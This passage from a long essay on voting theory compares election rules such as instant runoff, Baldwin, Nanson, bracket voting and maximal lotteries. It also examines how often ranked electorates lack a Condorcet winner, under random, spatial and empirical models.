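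A margin-based rule must give the same answer all three times. Minimax, for instance, declares a tie between A, B and D. Under elimination rules, first choices can not only break that tie but also elect a candidate outside it. If we add seven copies each of CABD and DBAC instead of one opposite pair, the margins stay the same, but the first choices are now 3 for A, 3 for B, 7 for C and 10 for D. Instant runoff removes A and B, all six of their ballots go to C, and C beats D by 13 to 10. Woodall's rule and Smith-AV also elect C, who has the largest loss of all and whom every rule in the last two sections would reject.

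### Should first choices decide?

One argument for using first choices is that when the head-to-head results conflict in a cycle, it is reasonable to look at something else on the ballots. The voters who cast BACD and DCAB disagree about every pair of candidates, but neither ranks A or C first. If it matters that an officeholder has keen supporters, these two ballots are evidence for B and D. A more practical argument is that a place that already uses instant runoff would only have to add a check for a Condorcet winner.

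However, B and D are also each the last choice of one of these voters, and a count of first choices ignores that. First choices also depend heavily on who else is running, since a candidate whom many voters rank second may have no first choices. In each of the three small elections above, the eliminated candidate had one fewer first choice than each of the two who stayed, and the final was 7 to 4. Holliday, Ding and Pacuit used the principle that opposite ballots should cancel out to justify margin-based rules. Anyone who accepts that principle has to reject all four hybrids.

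Instant runoff and all four hybrids also violate monotonicity, the condition that ranking a candidate lower should never make that candidate win. Green-Armytage shows this with an example in which seven voters cast ABC, ten BCA and six CAB. C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and A beats B by 13 to 10. If two of the BCA voters moved C above B, A would have the fewest first choices and drop out instead, and B would win.

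These rules can also give voters a reason to stay at home. With four ABC ballots, five BCA and six CAB, A drops out and B wins. If two more ABC voters turn up, B has the fewest first choices instead, and C beats A by 11 to 6. The newcomers have replaced their second choice with their last. (Green-Armytage's version adds one voter and relies on a tie-break.)

Minimax and Ranked Pairs avoid the first problem, but every rule that elects Condorcet winners has some version of the second. The main argument for accepting both problems is resistance to strategic voting, which Green-Armytage found in simulations. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, prove that with random rankings, instant runoff keeps some of this resistance however large the electorate grows.

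### Eliminating by total margin

Elimination can use Borda scores instead of first choices. Baldwin's rule, from 1926, removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among those who remain, and repeats. Nanson's rule, from 1882, removes everyone with a below-average score at each stage, according to *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (2011). Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, call that version strict Nanson, and define Nanson's rule as also removing candidates whose score is exactly average. When there is no Condorcet winner, Black's rule elects the candidate with the highest Borda score without eliminating anyone first.

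Total margins can again be used in place of Borda scores. Each match adds its margin to one candidate's total and subtracts the same amount from the other's, so the average total is always zero. A Condorcet winner has only positive margins and stays above average no matter how many rivals have been eliminated, so neither Baldwin's nor Nanson's rule can eliminate that candidate.

Goto and Nakada prove that a rule that eliminates by Borda score in this way always elects the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if it never removes a candidate with an above-average score. Any candidate with a positive total might be the Condorcet winner. If A's total is 10, for example, A wins every match under some set of margins that gives all the candidates the same totals. Baldwin's rule removes as few candidates as possible at each stage, and Nanson's removes as many as the theorem allows.

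In the first set of margins from the earlier sections, the totals are 10 for A, 2 for B, −14 for C and 2 for D. Black's rule elects A, which has the highest total. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules both remove C first. Without the matches against C, A's total falls by 6, B's falls by 10 and D's rises by 2, so the new totals are 4 for A, −8 for B and 4 for D. Both rules then remove B, and D wins the election by beating A.

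In the second set, the totals for A, B, C and D are 10, 12, −8 and −14. Black's rule elects B. Nanson's rule removes C and D together and elects A, who beats B by 2. Baldwin's rule removes only D at first, but it also elects A, because A is the Condorcet winner among the remaining three.

| Rule | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A | B |
| Baldwin | D | A |
| Nanson | D | A |

Baldwin's and Nanson's rules can also choose different winners. If D's margin over A in the nine-ballot example rises from 3 to 5 and the other margins stay the same, the totals are 1 for A, 9 for B, −9 for C and −1 for D. Nanson's rule removes C and D, and A wins by beating B. Baldwin's rule removes only C, which changes the totals to −2 for A, 0 for B and 2 for D. It then removes A, and B wins by beating D.

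Recalculating the totals partly answers the objection that a large win over a weak candidate shouldn't decide an election. With five candidates, Black's rule can elect someone outside the Smith set. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with margins of 10, each of them beats D and E by 2, and D beats E by 50. D's total is 44 and A, B and C each have 4, so Black's rule elects D. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules remove E first, so D's win by 50 no longer counts. D's total falls to −6, and they remove D next.

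Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, which eliminate candidates with low Borda scores, always elect someone from the Smith set. A candidate's Borda score is above average when its margins of victory add up to more than its margins of defeat. When we add up these margins for all members of the Smith set, the matches between members cancel out, leaving only their wins over outsiders. The total is therefore positive as long as any outsider remains, so at least one member is above average and stays in.

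All three rules depend only on margins, so adding a pair of opposite ballots to any of the three elections doesn't change their results. Like instant runoff, Baldwin's rule violates monotonicity, because moving the winner up on some ballots can make it lose. Suppose A beats B by 8, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 8. C has the lowest total margin, −2, and drops out, so A wins. If three voters who ranked B just above A swap the two, A's margin over B grows to 14 and B's total falls to −4. B now drops out, and C beats A.

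Both rules have had some use. Goto and Nakada mention elections at the University of Melbourne and municipal elections in Marquette, Michigan. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was so complicated. Computers have made the arithmetic easy, but voters would still have to understand why a candidate's total changes when another candidate is eliminated.

### Matches in sequence

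Legislatures often vote on two options at a time, with the winner facing the next option until the list ends. A Condorcet winner wins in any order, but when there is a cycle, the order can determine which option wins.

Suppose three voters with the ballots ABCD, BCDA and DABC vote first on A against B, then on the winner against D, and finally on that winner against C. A beats B, D beats A, and C beats D, each by two votes to one. C wins, although all three voters prefer B to C. B and C never meet because B loses to A in the first match.

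The four candidates can be matched in 12 possible orders, since it makes no difference which of the first two comes first. A wins under five of them, B and D under three each, and C only under the one just described. Whoever sets the order and knows the voters' preferences can therefore elect any of the four candidates.

Entering late generally helps a candidate when matches follow a fixed order. With four candidates, the last to enter needs only one win, while the first two need three each. Trick shows in *Small Binary Voting Trees* that the last to enter always wins a three-way cycle, because that candidate beats whichever of the other two wins the first match.

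Playing more matches can also be a disadvantage. Trick considers a schedule in which A plays B, A also plays C, and the winners of those two matches meet. In a three-way cycle A cannot win, because A loses to either B or C and then has to play the same opponent again. If a conjecture by Srivastava and Trick is correct, schedules of matches among four candidates can produce 1,601,806,640,625 different rules for choosing a winner, all of which elect the Condorcet winner when there is one.

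The ballots, rather than an official, can set the order of matches. Foley describes Bottom Two Runoff, in which the two candidates with the fewest first choices play a match and the loser drops out. This repeats, with first choices recounted each time, until one candidate remains. In Green-Armytage's second example, D has no first choices and A has four, so they play first and D wins. C then beats D, and B beats C to win the election.

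Apart from ties, this order prevents the result in which C won although everyone preferred B. If every voter ranks B above C, then C has no first choices while B remains, so C must play in every match. B could be eliminated only by losing to C, which is impossible because every voter prefers B.

### A bracket with two semifinals

Foley prefers Bracket Voting, which has two semifinals and a final, a format voters know from sport. Officials can work out the results of all three matches from one set of ranked ballots, or the state can hold the semifinals in September and the final in November.

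The winner needs two wins. In the four-way cycle C and D have only one each, so A or B must win. There are three possible pairings:

| Semifinals | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, C beats D | A beats C | A |
| A beats C, B beats D | A beats B | A |
| D beats A, B beats C | B beats D | B |

A wins unless the draw pairs A with D, the only candidate who beats A. The bracket also can't elect someone whom every voter ranks below another candidate. That other candidate would beat the winner and everyone the winner had beaten, and so would be a Condorcet winner, which these elections don't have.

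The draw matters even more when three candidates form a cycle and all three beat the fourth. Whoever plays the fourth candidate in the semifinal wins the election, because the other semifinal is always won by the cycle member whom that candidate beats. Any of the three can therefore win, depending on the draw.

Foley seeds the candidates as in a sports tournament, so the first seed faces the fourth and the second faces the third. In the version for Alaska, the seeding would "presumably" follow the number of votes in the preliminary round, but Foley also allows other criteria or a random draw. Two other versions have no preliminary round. In one, the four candidates with the most petition signatures qualify, and the number of signatures determines their seeding. Voters may sign several petitions, so this resembles approval voting, in which voters can support as many candidates as they like.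 In the other, the four parties with the most registered voters each nominate a candidate, and the largest party's nominee is the first seed.

None of these methods uses the ranked ballots. A high seed is not necessarily an advantage. Suppose the preliminary votes match the first choices in Green-Armytage's first example. D, the Condorcet loser, is the first seed, and A, whom no voter ranks first, is the fourth. A beats D, B beats C, and A beats B in the final. If A and C had swapped seeds, C would have won.

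Foley accepts this dependence on the path. On this view, no result is right independently of the procedure when there is no Condorcet winner, so a fair procedure that voters understand is enough. Bracket Voting also has a practical advantage over rules that count wins first, because it never needs a second rule to break ties among the leaders.

But the comparison with sport is weaker when voters submit rankings, because the ballots contain the results of all six matches among four candidates. A tournament leaves some matches unplayed, so nobody knows how they would have ended. With rankings, if B wins because A had to play D in the semifinal, anyone can check that a majority preferred A to B. Holding the semifinals and final on separate days would hide that majority, though it might still exist.

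### Choosing by weighted chance

Drawing the bracket at random would in effect make the election a lottery. In the four-way cycle, A would have a two-thirds chance of winning and B a one-third chance, whatever the margins. Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984, instead use the margins to set the chances.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, define maximal lotteries through a game. Two players each name a candidate without knowing the other's choice. The player whose candidate wins the head-to-head match receives the margin of victory from the other player. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should always name that candidate. In a cycle, an opponent can beat any predictable choice, so a player does best by choosing at random, and the best probabilities to use are those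 of the maximal lottery. No candidate has a positive average margin against a candidate drawn from this lottery.

In a three-way cycle, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin of the match between the other two. The table applies this to Condorcet's second election, where B beat C, C beat A and A beat B.

| Candidate | Match between the other two | Margin | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
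| A | B against C | 24 | 60% |
| B | C against A | 10 | 25% |
| C | A against B | 6 | 15% |

We can check the result by comparing the lottery with A. The lottery picks B 25 per cent of the time, and B loses to A by 6, an average loss of 1.5. It picks C 15 per cent of the time, and C beats A by 10, an average gain of 1.5. When it picks A the margin is zero, so the lottery ties with A overall. It also ties with B and with C.

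B has the smallest loss and would win under Condorcet's rule, but the lottery gives B only one chance in four. A lottery that moved probability from A or C to B would lose to A on average. Some authors ignore the margins and use only who won each match, which gives each candidate in a three-way cycle one chance in three.

The ballots ABCD, BCDA and DABC also give A, B and D one chance in three each. C has no chance, because a maximal lottery never selects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival. For the first set of margins, the probabilities are one-half for D, one-third for B, one-sixth for A and zero for C.

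Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies two conditions, so every method that doesn't use chance fails at least one of them. First, if two separate groups of voters would choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they vote together. Second, adding near-copies of one candidate should leave the other candidates' chances unchanged, and the copies should split that candidate's chance in the same proportions as if only they were running.

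Even so, a new candidate can improve another candidate's chances. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer A to B, so B has no chance when only A and B run. If C enters and completes a cycle with equal margins, B's chance rises to one in three.

*A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a way to approximate a maximal lottery without collecting rankings. An urn contains many balls, each labelled with an option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls at random, picks the option they prefer, relabels the other ball to match, and returns both. The preferred option is the decision for that round. Occasionally a random ball is relabelled with a random option, so that no option disappears for good. If the urn is large and random relabelling is rare, then over many rounds each option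 wins a share of rounds close to its probability in the maximal lottery.

This suits groups that repeatedly make the same kind of decision, such as colleagues choosing where to have lunch. In an election for public office, however, the draw happens only once, and the loser may have had the better odds. Rivest and Shen, in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, nevertheless propose the margin-based version as a practical voting system. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that using lotteries for an office such as the US presidency would be highly controversial, but they point out that ancient Athens chose officials by lot and that a maximal lottery always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

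## How often would random rankings leave no Condorcet winner?

The crudest estimate ignores the ballots and treats each head-to-head match as a coin toss, so every pattern of wins and losses is equally likely. With N candidates, each candidate has a 1/2^(N−1) chance of winning all N − 1 matches. Only one candidate can do this, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is N/2^(N−1), as Kok, Shentrup and Smith note in *Condorcet cycles*. The chance of having no Condorcet winner is therefore 1/4 with three candidates, 1/2 with four and 11/16 with five.

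Coin tosses are a poor model of an election because the same ballots decide every match. In a standard alternative, called impartial culture, each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings, all with equal probability. There are six rankings of three candidates, 24 of four and 120 of five. Real voters don't behave like this, but the model favours no candidate and is simple enough for exact calculations.

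The table gives the percentage of elections without a Condorcet winner. The impartial-culture figures come from probabilities that Harrison-Trainor collects from earlier work.

| Model | Three candidates | Four candidates | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss matches | 25.00 | 50.00 | 68.75 |
| Impartial culture, 3 voters | 5.56 | 11.11 | 16.00 |
| Impartial culture, 5 voters | 6.94 | 13.89 | 19.95 |
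| Impartial culture, 15 voters | 8.20 | 16.40 | 23.50 |
| Impartial culture, limit for many voters | 8.77 | 17.55 | 25.13 |

Under impartial culture, the probability of having no Condorcet winner rises as voters or candidates are added. Jerry Kelly conjectured in 1974 that it always does, and Kim and Shin (2026) proved this for odd numbers of voters in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*. In these elections, a Condorcet winner always becomes less likely when two voters are added to a race with at least three candidates, or when a candidate is added to a race with at least three voters.

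When the number of voters is even, matches can tie, and this changes how the chance of an outright winner varies with the number of voters. *Condorcet proportions and Kelly's conjectures* (Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin, 1979) showed that with three candidates and an even number of voters, the chance that somebody wins both matches outright rises as voters are added, towards the same limit as for odd numbers. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari) shows that the chance of a tie in any one match is at most about 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of voters. This gives at most about 8 per cent for 100 voters and less than 0.1 per cent for a million.

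### Why consistent ballots make cycles rarer

A ranked ballot cannot contain a cycle, and some of this consistency survives when the ballots are added together. Among candidates A, B and C, a random ballot is equally likely to put A first, second or last. A beats both B and C if ranked first, loses to both if ranked last, and beats only one of them if ranked second. A's two comparisons therefore agree on two-thirds of ballots and disagree on one-third, which gives a correlation of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A's margins against B and C have the same correlation, since each is a sum over the voters.

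With many voters, the margins approximately follow a joint normal distribution. The chance that A's margins over B and C are both positive is 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π, or about 0.304, compared with 0.25 if the two results were independent. If A beats B, the chance that A also beats C is therefore about 61 per cent. Each of the three candidates has the same chance of winning both matches, and only one can do so, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is three times 0.304, or 91.2 per cent. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this figure in 1952.

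Kim and Shin's proof uses a construction that works for any number of candidates. Each voter gives every candidate a random score between 0 and 1 and ranks the candidates by score, which produces random rankings. Suppose three voters give A scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The first voter prefers A to any given rival with probability 0.8, because that is the chance that the rival's score is lower. For the other two voters, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. The chance that at least two of the three prefer A to that rival is 0.612.

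Once A's scores are fixed, A's matches against different rivals are independent, so A beats all four rivals with probability 0.612⁴, or 14 per cent. The scores 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 are equally likely, and they reduce A's chance of beating a given rival to 0.388 and of beating all four to 2.3 per cent. Averaged over these two cases, A beats a given rival half the time but beats all four 8.1 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent if each match were a separate coin toss. Clean sweeps are more common than with coin tosses because high scores help A in every match.

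### Why the four-candidate rate is exactly double

In every impartial-culture row of the table, the figure for four candidates is twice the figure for three, apart from rounding. Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin (1979), in *A progress report on Kelly's majority conjectures*, credit the exact relation to a 1976 paper by Gehrlein and Fishburn. For large electorates it is older. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, trace it to work by May in 1971 and Fishburn in 1973. (This was Robert May, not the Kenneth May who proved the theorem about two candidates.)

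To prove this, let p₂ be the chance that A beats both B and C, and let p₃ be the chance that A beats B, C and D. Let P(3) and P(4) be the chances of a Condorcet winner among three and four candidates. Since each candidate is equally likely to be the winner, P(3) = 3p₂ and P(4) = 4p₃.

Next, find the chance that A loses all three matches. Start from 1 and subtract the chances that A beats B, that A beats C and that A beats D, which are 1/2 each. This subtracts too much when A wins two matches, so add back p₂ for each of the three pairs of rivals. Finally, subtract p₃ to correct the count for the case where A wins all three. The result is

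1 − 3/2 + 3p₂ − p₃.

Reversing every ballot turns three losses for A into three wins. Under impartial culture, a set of ballots and its reversal are equally likely, so the expression above must equal p₃. This gives 2p₃ = 3p₂ − 1/2. Doubling both sides gives 4p₃ = 6p₂ − 1, which is

P(4) = 2P(3) − 1.

The chance of having no Condorcet winner, 1 − P(4), is therefore exactly 2(1 − P(3)).

Counting three-way cycles shows why elections with four candidates lack a Condorcet winner twice as often as elections with three. Four candidates form four groups of three, so the average number of three-way cycles per election is four times the chance of a cycle in any one group. An election has one three-way cycle if a Condorcet winner beats all three candidates in it, one if a Condorcet loser loses to all three, two if all four candidates form a cycle, and none otherwise. The first two cases are equally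 likely because reversing every ranking turns one into the other. The average therefore stays the same if we count zero cycles in the first case and two in the second. Every election without a Condorcet winner then counts as two cycles, and every other election counts as zero, so four times the three-candidate rate equals twice the four-candidate rate.

The argument rests on three assumptions: no match is tied, the model treats the candidates alike, and any set of ballots is as likely as its reversal. It also works for small electorates. With three voters and three candidates, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of ballots produce a cycle, so the chance of having no Condorcet winner is 1/18. With four candidates it is 1/9. With five voters, the rates are 6.94 per cent for three candidates and 13.89 per cent for four.

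Reversal is the assumption that matters most. Without equal treatment of the candidates, the four-candidate rate is still twice the *average* rate for the four groups of three. Without reversal, this relationship can fail. For example, an electorate that always casts the ballots BCAD, CDAB and DBAC never has a Condorcet winner, because B, C and D form a cycle and each of them beats A. Only one of the four groups of three forms a cycle, so twice the average rate is 50 per cent, while the true four-candidate rate is 100 per cent.

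The three-candidate figure must also apply when one candidate is removed from a four-candidate election and the voters stay the same. Under impartial culture it always does, because deleting D from a random ranking of four candidates leaves a random ranking of three.

The same method does not give the rate for five candidates. In the expression for the chance that A loses to all four rivals, the chance that A beats all four now has a plus sign instead of a minus sign. Setting the two chances equal therefore cancels the unknown and leaves only the equation for four candidates. The limit of 25.13 per cent has to be calculated from an integral, which Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari include in their formula. The method works again for six candidates and gives the answer in terms of the results for three and five.

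### How likely is each pattern?

Harrison-Trainor gives the limiting probability of each four-candidate pattern under impartial culture. The table compares them with the shares that coin tosses would produce.

| Pattern | Coin tosses | Impartial culture | One labelled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order with no cycle | 37.5% | 73.95% | 3.08% |
| Condorcet winner above a three-way cycle | 12.5% | 8.50% | 1.06% |
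| Three-way cycle above a loser | 12.5% | 8.50% | 1.06% |
| Four-way cycle | 37.5% | 9.05% | 0.38% |

Any particular full order, such as ABCD, is about eight times as likely as any particular four-way cycle. Four-way cycles are still slightly more common overall than three-way cycles above a loser, because names can be assigned to a four-way cycle in 24 ways and to the other pattern in only eight. So about half of the elections without a Condorcet winner have two leaders, and the rest have three.

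Gehrlein and Fishburn found a way to calculate these values exactly. They calculated the chance that A and B each beat both C and D, which produces a full order however the other two matches turn out. There are six possible top pairs, so the chance of a full order is six times this, or 73.95 per cent. Subtracting that from the 82.45 per cent of elections with a Condorcet winner leaves 8.50 per cent for the harmless cycles, those below a winner. Reversing every ranking turns these into cycles above a loser, which are therefore equally likely. The four-way cycle accounts for the rest.

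For five candidates, Harrison-Trainor had to calculate the probabilities numerically. The next table combines types with the same win record.

| Win record without a Condorcet winner | Coin tosses | Impartial culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 3.9% | 6.77% |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 0 | 11.7% | 8.34% |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 23.4% | 6.46% |
| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 27.3% | 3.42% |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.3% | 0.14% |

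All five candidates have two losses each in only about one election in 720, or about one in 180 of those without a Condorcet winner. The disagreement over whether to compare the smallest or the worst loss in that pattern therefore concerns a very rare case, at least in this model. More often, in 3.4 per cent of elections, one candidate alone has the most wins but is not the Condorcet winner. That is about one in seven of the elections without a Condorcet winner, so a rule that counts wins needs a tie-break in the other six in seven.

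In about 60 per cent of the five-candidate elections without a Condorcet winner, one candidate loses every head-to-head match, which leaves at most four in contention. If each match were decided by a coin toss, the figure would be 23 per cent.

Among these patterns, the more three-way cycles a labelled version contains, the less likely it is. Harrison-Trainor conjectures that this holds for any number of candidates and confirms it for up to five. Harrison-Trainor states the conjecture in terms of the sum of the squares of the candidates' wins, which is larger when there are fewer three-way cycles. Some five-candidate patterns with the same number of cycles still have slightly different probabilities.

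### Cycles with large margins are rarer still

Harrison-Trainor also proves a result about the margins themselves. Any set of margins splits into a part that fits an order of strength and a part that is purely circular. With three candidates, the circular part is the average margin around the circle. In Condorcet's second election, A beat B by 6, B beat C by 24 and C beat A by 10, so the average is 13⅓. Subtracting this from each margin removes the cycle and leaves B ahead of A by 7⅓, A ahead of C by 3⅓, and B ahead of C by 10⅔, the sum of the other two.

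Among results whose squared margins have the same sum, those with a larger circular part are less likely, and the difference grows quickly with the margins. Suppose 10,000 random voters rank three candidates. By Harrison-Trainor's formula, a cycle in which all three margins are 100 is about 20 times less likely than the order ABC with the same margins. If all the margins are 200, the cycle is more than 100,000 times less likely.

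Under impartial culture, voters split almost evenly between any two candidates, so nearly every match is narrow and most cycles contain at least one narrow result. A typical margin is about the square root of the number of voters. For a million voters, that is 1,000 votes, or 0.1 per cent of the total.

### When every tally is equally likely

Under another common model, impartial anonymous culture, every possible tally of the ballots is equally likely. A tally is the number of voters who cast each ranking, such as 40 for ABC, 25 for BCA and so on. With two voters and three candidates, there are 21 tallies, and in six of them both voters cast the same ballot. The voters therefore agree completely with probability 2/7, compared with 1/6 under impartial culture.

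The voters are no longer independent. This is equivalent to having them vote one after another, with each ranking becoming more likely every time somebody chooses it. Some rankings therefore end up much more popular than others, and the margins in the matches are wide. With four candidates and a large electorate, a typical margin is about 20 per cent of the votes, as in a 60–40 result.

Such decisive results don't remove most of the cycles. In *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections*, Bruns, Ichim and Söger (2017) confirm Gehrlein's result that the limiting rate for four candidates is exactly 331/2048, or 16.2 per cent. They treat the tallies as points in a 23-dimensional shape and measure the volume of the region without a Condorcet winner. In *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, Bruns and Ichim (2021) extend the method to five candidates,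 which takes 119 dimensions.

| Candidates | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 8.77% | 6.25% |
| Four | 17.55% | 16.16% |
| Five | 25.13% | 24.74% |

The gap comes from the dependence between voters, and it narrows as candidates are added. The matches have the same correlations in both models, but the margins are distributed differently. Under impartial anonymous culture in a large electorate, each margin in a three-candidate election depends on the random shares of only six rankings. With five candidates, it depends on the shares of 120, and the sum of that many random shares is close to the normal distribution that independent voters produce.

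The percentages for the individual patterns are also similar. Bruns and colleagues' volumes give 76.0 per cent for a full order, 7.9 per cent for each of the two patterns with a single three-way cycle, and 8.3 per cent for the four-way cycle.

The four-candidate rate of 16.16 per cent is more than twice the three-candidate rate of 6.25 per cent because the model does not meet the doubling rule's condition about removing a candidate. It meets the other conditions, since it treats candidates alike and makes reversed tallies equally likely. If D withdraws from a four-candidate election, each ranking of the other three receives the ballots of four longer rankings, which makes the shares more even than in the three-candidate version of the model. Any given three of the four candidates form a cycle with probability 8.08 per cent, exactly half the four-candidate rate.

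The rates stay high in these two models because both candidates in any match are equally likely to win, however many people vote, and not because of near-ties.

### When the population has a favourite

The Mallows model drops that assumption. It starts from a reference order, say ABC, and a ranking is less likely the more swaps of neighbouring candidates are needed to reach it from that order. Suppose each swap halves the probability. Then out of every 21 voters, on average eight rank ABC, four each rank ACB and BAC, two each rank BCA and CAB, and one ranks CBA. A is above B on 14 of the 21 ballots, or two-thirds.

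Caizergues and colleagues show that with three candidates, the chance that the favourite is not the Condorcet winner shrinks exponentially as voters are added. The favourite fails mainly by losing to the second candidate in the reference order. If each swap away from that order halves a ranking's probability, then by their formula the chance of failure is about 3 in 10,000 for 101 voters. The chance of having no Condorcet winner is smaller still, because in some of these failures another candidate wins every match.

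Adding a fourth or fifth candidate does not weaken A's position against B. Exchanging A and B on any ballot changes the number of swaps by exactly one, so A still ranks above B on two-thirds of ballots, and A's lead over the others is larger.

If a swap does not reduce a ranking's probability, the Mallows model becomes impartial culture. The population is then exactly tied in every match, which is the only reason the limit stays at 17.5 per cent. Even the slightest preference for the reference order changes that limit. Suppose 50.5 per cent of the population prefer A to B. With 10,000 voters, A's expected margin is 100, which is no larger than the typical random variation. With a million voters, the expected margin is 10,000 and the typical variation only 1,000, so an upset is almost impossible.

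Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's general formula makes this precise for voters drawn independently from the same population. As the electorate grows, a match stays uncertain only if the population is evenly split on it. In every other match, the candidate preferred by the population's majority becomes almost certain to win.

This also means that a large electorate doesn't make a Condorcet winner more likely if majority preferences in the population form a cycle. Suppose each voter is equally likely to have the ranking ABCD, BCDA, CDAB or DABC. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with the support of three-quarters of the population. With enough voters, there will almost certainly be no Condorcet winner.

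In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) points out that other distributions of rankings can make a Condorcet winner much less likely than impartial culture does, contrary to what some authors had suggested. The paper also determines the minimum probability for every number of candidates and every odd number of voters. Impartial culture may still overstate how often real elections lack a Condorcet winner, but showing this requires data about voters, because impartial culture doesn't give a mathematical upper limit.

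### When voters and candidates have positions

Spatial models give a reason why real populations might not be tied or cyclic. In these models, each voter and candidate has a position, for example on economic and social policy, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest.

If all the positions lie on one line, there is always a Condorcet winner, apart from ties. With an odd number of voters, the winner is the candidate nearest to the middle voter. Against a rival on the left, that candidate gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone to the right, which is a majority. The same argument works for a rival on the right. This is a special case of a theorem by Duncan Black, which Kok and colleagues cite as a reason to expect fewer cycles in real elections than in random ones. A line also limits which rankings can occur. Four candidates have six midpoints between them, which divide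 the line into seven sections, and all voters in a section have the same ranking, so at most seven of the 24 rankings can occur.

With two or more dimensions, cycles are possible, but they don't occur in a population of voters spread symmetrically around a centre, as in a bell-shaped distribution. The line midway between any two candidates separates their supporters, and the side that contains the centre has more than half of the voters. Each candidate therefore beats every candidate farther from the centre, which rules out a cycle.

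A cycle can still arise by chance in a finite electorate, but the risk falls as the number of voters grows. In one spatial model of three-candidate elections, which matched real ranked ballots better than the other models tested, cycles occurred in 5 per cent of elections with 100 voters, 0.5 per cent with 1,000 and 0.06 per cent with 10,000. Roughly this rate of decline is expected, because chance can turn a majority ranking into a cycle only when all three candidates are almost equally far from the centre, which requires two near-coincidences at once. With ten times as many voters, each near-coincidence is about √10 times less likely, so both together are about ten times less likely.

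Other simulations used 201 voters and five candidates in two or four dimensions. The share of elections with no Condorcet winner was 2 per cent or less in every version, compared with about 25 per cent under impartial culture.

The low rates in spatial models depend largely on most voters being spread symmetrically around a common centre. The rates are not low when voters belong to three distant camps of similar size. Kok and colleagues reproduce an example from William Poundstone in which voters choose a site for a state capital. The voters live in three separate population centres, and everyone prefers a nearer site to a more distant one. The three groups have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so the majorities form a cycle, and adding voters in the same places would not remove it.

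Researchers can also estimate a model's parameters from real ballots. Kok and colleagues report that Tideman did this with 87 elections and calculated that an unlimited electorate would have no Condorcet winner in 1.0 per cent of cases with three candidates, 2.0 per cent with four and 2.7 per cent with five. They also refer to a later correction of these numbers, so only their rough size is reliable. The rates are about one-ninth of those under impartial culture, but they again roughly double from three candidates to four.

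## How often do real electorates lack a Condorcet winner?

About one in a hundred elections for public office lacks a Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, where each voter's ranking is drawn at random, the rate with many voters would be more than one in six for four candidates and one in four for five. Small online polls come much closer to these rates than public elections do.

### Ballots, surveys and ratings

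The most direct evidence comes from ranked ballots. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections of them. The American collection has 538 contests, 510 for local, state and federal offices and 28 for posts in the American Psychological Association. All but two have a Condorcet winner. So do all 328 Australian contests, for mayors and state legislators, and 1,056 of the 1,070 contests for Scottish councils. Together, 16 of these 1,936 contests (0.8 per cent) lack a Condorcet winner. The fourth collection has 22,309 polls from the online voting service CIVS, and only 73.6 per cent of them have a Condorcet winner.

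Few countries use ranked ballots, so surveys cover more countries. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Anyone who rated A above B counted as preferring A. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that ruled out a Condorcet winner, and only one of the 41 presidential elections did.

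Two other studies turned different kinds of data into elections. *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets* (Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith) used film ratings from Netflix. Four films were the candidates, and the voters were the users who had given each film a different rating. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (Boehmer and Schaar, 2022) used sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities. In some of its elections, the candidates are racing drivers and each race is a voter.

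| Data | Study | Contests | Average voters | Average candidates | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ranked elections | Todd and Volić | 538 | 70,794 | 5 | 99.6% |
| Australian elections | Todd and Volić | 328 | 48,475 | 6 | 100% |
| Scottish council elections | Todd and Volić | 1,070 | 5,125 | 7 | 98.7% |
| Surveys after national elections | Barbaro and Kurella | 253 | 1,730 | Up to 9 | 99.6% |
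| Netflix ratings of four films | Mattei and colleagues | 11.4 million | About 500 | 4 | About 99.8% |
| Sport, music charts and indicators | Boehmer and Schaar | 500 per dataset | 30 | 15 | 86% |
| Online polls | Todd and Volić | 22,309 | 33 | 9 | 73.6% |

(The averages for online polls cover only the polls that have a Condorcet winner.)

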